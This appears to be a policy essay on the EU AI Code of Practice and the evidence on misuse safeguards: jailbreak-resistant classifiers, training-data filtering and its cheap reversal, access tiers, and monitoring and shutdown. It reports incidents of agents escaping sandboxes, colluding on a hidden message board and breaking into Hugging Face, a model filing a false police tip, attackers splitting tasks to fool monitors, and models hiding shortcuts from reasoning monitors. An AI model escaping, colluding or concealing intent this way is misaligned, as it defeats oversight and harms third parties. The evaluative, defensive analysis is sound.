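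Signatories of the Code promise safety mitigations appropriate to the model's whole life, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) shows in comparing the Code with developers' frameworks. The Code's examples include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages, all of which can be preventive. The Code also lists monitoring inputs and outputs, which may reveal misuse only after it happens.

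The Code also requires mitigations to be robust against deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks, and signatories must keep assessing how well the mitigations work. A developer that never attacked its own classifier therefore could not show that it had complied. But the Code sets no minimum success rate for mitigations, so the Commission would have to decide whether to challenge a developer that accepted a weak result.

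Signatories must name the kinds of attacker their security measures are meant to stop. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter also covers risks from insiders. This may go further than Anthropic's security standard of May 2025, which did not cover sophisticated insiders. The Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to fully implement the security measures.

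Before putting a model on the market, developers must also send a report on its risks and mitigations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They don't need the Office's approval to release the model. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days when a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

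CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is stricter than most company frameworks in one respect, because a signatory answers to a regulator for how it applies its own criteria.

### Who signed, and who can enforce it

The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories to the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Developers that don't sign still have the same legal duties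 and must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over new general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists recalls among these powers. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the Act, gives the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

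The European Commission has said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. It does not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered a recall by early December 2026, four months after it gained these powers. Nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that companies build on their own models, such as a developer's chatbot. For those systems, the Office can inspect business premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. An inspector with access to a system can check whether a safeguard is running.

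### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases a new frontier model. From Monday to Wednesday, a user uses the model to help write malware for a power company's control system. On Thursday, the user cuts off electricity to a city.

The duties most likely to prevent the attack apply before Monday. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks, which would include serious help with cyberattacks. Under the Code, the developer must also decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and send its report to the AI Office. A classifier that withheld the dangerous code would probably have stopped this user. The developer could have used one, but neither the Act nor the Code specifically requires it to.

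The Act's duty to mitigate risk continues while a user is misusing a model, but it sets no deadline for detecting or stopping the misuse. For example, if an automated monitor flags a conversation on Tuesday about an attack planned for Thursday, suspending the account that afternoon may prevent the attack. Staff who review flagged conversations every Friday would find it a day after the attack.

The power company may have duties too. If it uses AI as a safety component in running the grid, that AI system counts as high-risk, and from December 2027 the system's provider must make it resistant to attack and design it so that staff can intervene. National authorities would normally supervise the system, since the Digital Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from the AI Office's new powers over companies' own systems. The chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because someone used it to attack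 a grid.

The developer has two days to report the blackout after it becomes aware that its model was involved. If investigators trace the software to the user's account three weeks after the attack, the developer could report on day 23 and still be on time. It might also argue for a longer deadline if engineers restored the power within six hours, because the two-day limit covers disruption that is serious and irreversible.

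The developer can then ban the user and strengthen its safeguards. The Commission can demand information, request further measures, or fine the developer if it broke the rules. In a severe case, the Commission could order a recall, though this would not reach copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

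## How well do safeguards that block misuse work?

The best blocking classifiers stop over 95% of jailbreaks in automated tests, refuse few legitimate requests and cost little to run. Skilled testers still get past them, but doing so on the best-defended systems now takes hours instead of minutes. Refusal training alone does little to stop someone with a working jailbreak. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than other changes to a model, but someone with the weights may be able to undo it for less than $100. There is little public evidence on how well identity checks keep attackers out.

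GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by Isabella Duan and colleagues (August 2026), describes five practices that developers currently use: filtering data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Evaluations help developers choose which of the other four to use. The report lists limitations and research priorities for all five. The evidence on monitoring in this section concerns classifiers that block answers.

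### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its blocking classifiers than most developers. Their training starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds of content, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers. The second classifier works token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and can stop an answer partway.

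In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype safeguard by paying people to break it. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the right concern if the attacker is a novice, who would need many detailed answers and couldn't tell which were wrong.

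About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

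The testers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had counted, so in those respects they had an easier task than most attackers would. The experiment showed that strong blocking was possible, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is more than any company would accept.

One report at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. In auditors' terms, the classifier's design was sound, but the control failed in operation.

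The team then built a cheaper version of the classifiers for chemical weapons, with more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested the same model with and without these classifiers, using kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that worked from 86% to under 5%. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers adapt to what they find.

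### A cheaper successor

In further testing, Anthropic found that this design had weaknesses, partly because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request. This worked better but used more compute, so they added a smaller classifier to pick out suspicious exchanges for the exchange classifier to check.

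The latest published version uses a linear probe as the first check. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

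| System | Testers' attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Latest, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system uses far less computing than the older one. If the older system used about as much as the one Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The extra computing was a real obstacle before, but it is now a weak reason for leaving a model unguarded.

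The refusal rate is also low, at about 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper, but the older system in their own table refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the new design, and the latest version refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate versions.

The evidence on robustness is good but thinner than the table suggests. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the latest version, testers found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that got answers to all eight questions. Four jailbreaks of the older system had got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours. But if the latest version were no better than the two-stage one, testers would be expected to find about 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence of which is stronger. The questions and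 the bounties also changed between rounds.

Results like these also depend on who is attacking the system. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

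### Expert effort, from minutes to hours

UK AISI tests safeguards in partnership with developers, with its staff acting as attackers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system tested. The forbidden information they obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

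Safeguards now take more effort to break. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, testing both on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection at several companies, including real-time monitoring, better safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

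This comparison is encouraging, but it covers only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. Some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even on a single model, UK AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden answers outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. One reason may be that companies build the extra classifiers for particular subjects. Another is that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

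More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so the score accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Buyers and regulators therefore can't use a model's capability, or another company's results, to judge how well that model's safeguards work.

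The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are also an imperfect measure of protection. If the expert publishes the jailbreak, anyone else can use it in minutes until the developer fixes the vulnerability. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it quickly after learning of the jailbreak, so the protection provided by a safeguard that takes seven hours to break depends partly on detection and correction.

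### Refusal training alone

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it good refusals or rewarding answers that people prefer. Nearly all the classifier results above are for models that already had this training. Refusal training probably stops most people who simply ask for something dangerous, and it doesn't require a second model to check each answer.

Refusal training does much less against jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from their bug bounty against different versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding a classifier that screens requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding another that screens answers cut it to 0.5%.

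Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attempts that would have worked on an unprotected model. The share was nearly the same in the chemical-weapons test, which kept only prompts that worked on an unprotected model. Refusal training stopped 14% of those. People or software designed the prompts in both sets as jailbreaks, so neither figure applies to ordinary requests.

Refusal training is also easy to remove from a model whose weights are available. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) can sometimes undo it with a few dozen harmful examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on what happens inside models, reports one explanation: safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it. Developers can't solve this just by training the model to refuse more,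 since it may turn down legitimate medical questions.

### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous documents before training begins is appealing because a jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model never learned, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, is the best-known test of filtering training data. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. Their filter combined a keyword list with a classifier and removed about 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

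The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the weights and retrains the model on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards that developers add after training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. This limits how well filtering works for modern agents, which constantly look things up.

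Anthropic got a more modest result in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the models' accuracy above random guessing by 33%. For instance, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score 45%. The models kept their beneficial abilities.

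Unlearning is an alternative to data filtering that avoids training a new model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared the two, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo the strictest filter, which removes individual tokens, as to undo a leading unlearning method. Undoing a filter that removes whole documents took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning. Filtering's advantage grew with model size, so unlearning looks like a poor substitute in larger models.

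### Buying the knowledge back

The *Deep Ignorance* filter may still not be very durable, even though it is ten times more durable than unlearning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost under $100, including around $50 for one fine-tuning run of about 10 hours on a high-end chip.

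The researchers, several of them from UK AISI, also ran an experiment on protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Companies and universities usually release such models with open weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but left them about as good on other proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, though, and some other families showed almost none.

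Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model tested, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, so a frontier-size model could cost much more, but nobody appears to have measured this.

These prices cover only computing. An attacker also needs the right data and enough skill to fine-tune a model, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers would have neither. For a terrorist group with no programmers, these requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the price, but they would hardly slow down a government laboratory. They may also become easier to meet as AI agents get better at training other models.

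Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning biology models could, in some cases, quickly recover knowledge that filtering had excluded. The filtered models contained some potentially dangerous signals even before fine-tuning.

Researchers are still trying to make suppressed capabilities harder to recover. The paper *DETER* (November 2026) suppresses a capability during training and measures how much fine-tuning it takes to restore it. It also tunes the simulated attacker's settings, which matters because a poorly tuned attack can make almost any safeguard look durable.

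### Access tiers

A developer can also give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss pathogen characteristics for vaccine work. It suggests that developers make it hard for one person to open many accounts and require users with extra access to secure their own systems.

Tiered access addresses the main drawback of the other safeguards. A classifier strict enough to stop most attackers will also refuse some legitimate virologists. If those virologists can get access through a trusted tier, the developer can be stricter with everyone else. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that could support this by concentrating dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model. A developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users.

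It is hard to say how well the checks work, because there appears to be no public study in which testers tried to get through a developer's identity checks and reported how often they succeeded. An attacker could lie about their purpose, steal a researcher's account or be a researcher themselves. Banks face similar problems, and their identity checks reduce fraud without ending it. But a bank can usually tell later that a payment was fraudulent, while a developer may never learn what a vetted user did with an answer.

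Access tiers may also become easier to bypass. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify biological AI tools or build their own. Someone who is denied access to a restricted tool might then ask an ordinary coding agent to recreate it. UK AISI has started testing how well leading agents can recreate such tools from published papers.

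### From harmful answers to actual harm

Suppose a classifier lets through only one attack in fifteen. That looks like a low rate, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *q* of success, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1/15 chance of success (*q* = 1/15), ten attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success and fifty give about 97%. This roughly matches the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A developer that bans people after a few blocked requests reduces the number of attempts, *n*, provided they can't open new accounts.

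Attempts to get past a safeguard are rarely independent, so its average failure rate can make it look more or less protective than it is. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which a weapon takes many steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the attacker needed ten detailed answers and had one independent try at each, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the safeguard would be far more protective than its failure rate suggests. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak gets all ten, and one without it might get six from the chatbot and look for the other four in a library or from a less guarded model.

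A harmful answer in a test also may not help anyone do harm. UK AISI points out that a model's willingness to comply doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Sharma and colleagues found that their automatic grading had trouble distinguishing ordinary knowledge from information that would help an attacker, and that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading. Jailbreaks can make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues gave a model difficult science questions under two jailbreaks, its accuracy dropped from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

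A blocked user can switch to another model, which jailbreak success rates don't measure. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Blocking misuse of the best closed models may therefore delay some kinds of harm more than it prevents them. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a later open model would help attackers find.

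### Limiting the model or guarding it

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that developers relied more on measures applied after deployment than on limiting what models can do. Those measures include blocking classifiers, so relying on them does not amount to preferring detection. The Forum argued that developers could implement and assess such measures more reliably. It also raised specific objections to limiting capability, before most of the evidence on filtering was published.

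The Forum worried that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses would severely damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Newer experiments suggest that careful filtering does little harm to neighboring subjects. But filtering still hurts scientists who need the excluded subject itself, since a model that knows little about viruses is a worse assistant for someone developing a vaccine. Access tiers would help these scientists but would require maintaining a second model.

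The Forum also worried that a model could work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts. If so, filtering might become less effective as models grow and reason better. In experiments so far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models, but even these are far smaller than frontier models, and the tests mostly measure knowledge or prediction rather than what an agent with a search engine can work out. The modest result at Anthropic lends some support to the Forum's concern.

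The Forum was right that modest effort could reverse unlearning. Filtering is harder to reverse, but the prices Maiwald and colleagues calculated are low enough that the difference may not matter against a competent attacker.

For a model that the developer hosts, the Forum's preference still looks correct. Anthropic's classifiers have withstood thousands of hours of attack with few serious failures, and the company can retrain them when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing a training-data filter means retraining the underlying model. Filtering could still serve as an extra layer at little risk, since its vulnerability to fine-tuning matters less when outsiders normally can't fine-tune the model without the developer's permission.

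The comparison reverses for models with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off its classifiers, ignore its access tiers and train away its refusals. Filtering the training data is the safeguard in this section most likely to last after release, but the best current estimates put the cost of undoing it below $100, not counting the data and skill required.

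## How well do monitoring and later response work?

Monitoring can prevent harm that takes days to develop if it covers the right activity and someone acts on what it finds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers about six weeks after a team at OpenAI noticed the first warning signs. OpenAI now aims to stop a dangerous workload within about an hour of spotting it, which would be fast enough for a similar break-in but too slow for harm that takes minutes. Banning users or withdrawing a model can limit further harm, but only while the developer still controls the model.

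### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its products, so that it could measure the models' full ability. Its main preventive control was isolation. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

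OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to be isolated but reached the internet. They exchanged notes on an improvised message board inside the company's systems and searched other companies' servers for answers to their tasks. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

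| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it meant for the controls |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents | Separation between agents fails |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices disallowed access | Isolation fails; detection works, but the response is inadequate |
| July 4–8 | Agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilds it | Correction is incomplete |
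| July 8 | Agents get back online and start a new message board | Isolation fails again |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers | OpenAI's reasoning monitors are not running on the test |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, having detected it itself | The victim's own controls work |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the test | OpenAI's detection and correction start |
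| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, notifies Hugging Face and tells the public | Response continues |

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They covered many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI did not run them on this evaluation, so their flag rate in the share-prevented formula was zero. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had concentrated on the "highest risk workloads", but a hacking test with the usual safeguards off seems to be one of those.

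OpenAI reasonably switched off the blocking classifiers for the test, since they would have hidden what the models could do. But a monitor can watch an agent without lowering its score, so OpenAI could have kept the detective controls while giving up some preventive ones.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied. It had also used what it learned to improve its monitoring for this type of behavior, so the result may not apply to new types of failure.

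OpenAI had about six weeks to respond after the warning signs in late May, which should have been plenty. One team saw an agent use the message board and get online without permission, but the people who led the security response in July did not know about the board or how much the agents were using it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

The July repair failed partly for the same reason. Responders blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations without understanding why the board had existed. The agents had a new board by July 8, the day the rebuild finished.

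Hugging Face's controls worked better. Its security team detected and stopped the activity on its servers, and the company disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert. That alert came eight days after the break-in, the same day the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### An hour from alert to shutdown

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first three steps below, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the last:

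1. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.
3. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
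4. Once someone decides to intervene, a central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers probably add only about 1%, but their task is narrower. OpenAI's investigators examine an agent's tools, available reasoning and full sequence of actions.

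Together, these targets allow 60 minutes and 35 seconds between a problem surfacing and the agent stopping. That is fast enough only if the problem would take longer than that to cause harm.

At Hugging Face, a response within an hour of detection would have stopped the agents in time, even if the monitor had taken a full day to detect them. The agents got back online on July 8 and broke in on July 11.

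According to OpenAI, another internal model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox and upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code. This left less time to respond, and the new system would have stopped the upload only if the monitor had flagged the attempt almost immediately.

Some steps in an incident take only minutes. During the July incident, one agent paused before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A response that took an hour from that exchange would have been far too slow.

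The 35 seconds account for only about 1% of the hour. Most of the rest is spent producing an alert and deciding whether to believe it. OpenAI could save up to 30 minutes by pausing the work before reviewing the alert, though this would interrupt more harmless work.

OpenAI is moving toward fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company's November overview describes an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

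All these figures are targets or design claims. There is less evidence about how well the controls work in practice, and one incident is discouraging. On September 20, an internal research model got online from a restricted training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

That is about two and a half times the combined target, although the target time is measured only from when the monitoring system flags a problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed and that OpenAI paused training again.

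OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. This is a sensible design for a kill switch because a fault then delays research instead of leaving an agent unsupervised. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week outside test of the company's monitoring, as it stood on July 21, found new weaknesses.

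### Two late discoveries at Anthropic

Anthropic has also found problems late. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report.

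The time to harm for a false tip could be very short, since detectives who believed this one might have questioned an innocent person within days. The police had marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, which may be right, but in this case the control that worked was the police's.

Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This preventive control makes slow detection less dangerous, but it may also make the tests less informative, because an agent working on saved copies of websites could behave differently from one on the live internet.

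The other case involved misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a group used the coding agent Claude Code to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese government sponsored the group, which got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

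Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November.

Detection came too late to prevent intrusions at the organizations the attackers had already entered, though a warning could still help them remove the attackers and change their passwords. The bans may have come in time for others on the list.

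Responding quickly matters more when an agent does the hacking. Claude sent thousands of requests, often several a second. At two requests a second, an attacker can make 7,200 in an hour, so a response time that would be good against a human hacker still gives an agent time to do a lot.

The attackers had also split the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security testing. A monitor that examined each task separately would have had trouble telling the attackers from a real security company. OpenAI similarly concludes that, for agents that run for days or weeks, checking individual actions isn't enough to track the purpose of the whole sequence.

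### A thousand false alarms for each real one

The monitors at both companies look for rare events among a huge number of ordinary ones, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one chatbot session in a million is harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it will produce on average:

- true alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
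- false alerts: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

There are therefore about a thousand false alerts for every true one, so slightly under 0.1% of alerts are real.

If the service handles ten million sessions a day, reviewers would get about 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take 833 hours, which is full-time work for more than a hundred people. Together, those reviewers would find nine or ten harmful sessions a day. After several hundred false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real one.

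Developers can reduce the reviewers' workload by adding a second automated check. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, the reviewers see about 100 false alerts and eight or nine true ones a day, which take roughly nine hours to review. However, the overall detection rate falls from 95% to 85.5%. The second check also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging the same legitimate security researchers.

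OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of checks that run before people respond, starting with probes on the model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. Each successive layer can examine fewer cases more carefully, but it also takes time, so layers that reduce false alarms may also delay real ones.

Blocking suspicious sessions immediately would solve the timing problem, but false alarms would then interrupt users. In the example, this would happen in about 10,000 harmless sessions a day.

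OpenAI made this kind of trade-off with its Astra model, whose monitors can automatically stop activity that looks unauthorized. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through the API stop.

False alerts are a much smaller problem where harmful behavior is more common. Suppose a developer uses the same monitor on 10,000 runs of a risky internal test, and one run in a hundred is harmful. The monitor would raise 95 true alerts and about ten false ones, so about nine in ten alerts would be real.

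A rate of one in a hundred may even be too low for some tests. OpenAI later built a simulation of the ExploitGym setting to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards. False alarms are a poor reason to leave a hacking evaluation unmonitored, even though they are a good reason to review only some of millions of public chats.

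### How a penalty can hide the evidence

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. Developers can accidentally make the reasoning less revealing, as Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026).

In one training run, Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended, but an error applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so anyone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the training had worked.

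But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so pressure meant to prevent bad behavior had instead made it harder to detect. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 88.8% of them before the change and 63.6% afterwards, even if it never missed a mention.

A year and a half earlier, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of their misbehavior and led them to hide their intent. Two developers have therefore seen the same effect, and Google cites its result as an example of why it does not penalize models for what they write in their reasoning.

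This limits how developers can use what their monitors find. If a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, training the model not to write such plans could leave the cheating in place and make the monitor less useful. It is safer to change the task so that cheating no longer works, or to reward the model for stopping when a task is impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards stopping.

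Monitoring an agent's actions as well as its reasoning gives some protection, because an agent that hides its plan still has to act on it. OpenAI's investigators examine both. But actions may reveal a plan later than the reasoning would have, which leaves less time to respond.

### Bans, rollbacks and withdrawals

After detecting a problem, a developer can ban a user, restore an earlier version of a model or withdraw the model entirely. These corrective controls are good at stopping more of the same harm, but they seldom undo the damage already done.

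Banning accounts is quick, but it probably does little to stop a government-backed group, which can open new accounts or move to another company's model. Anthropic's warnings to the organizations under attack may have been as useful as its bans, because they helped the victims no matter which tool the attackers used next.

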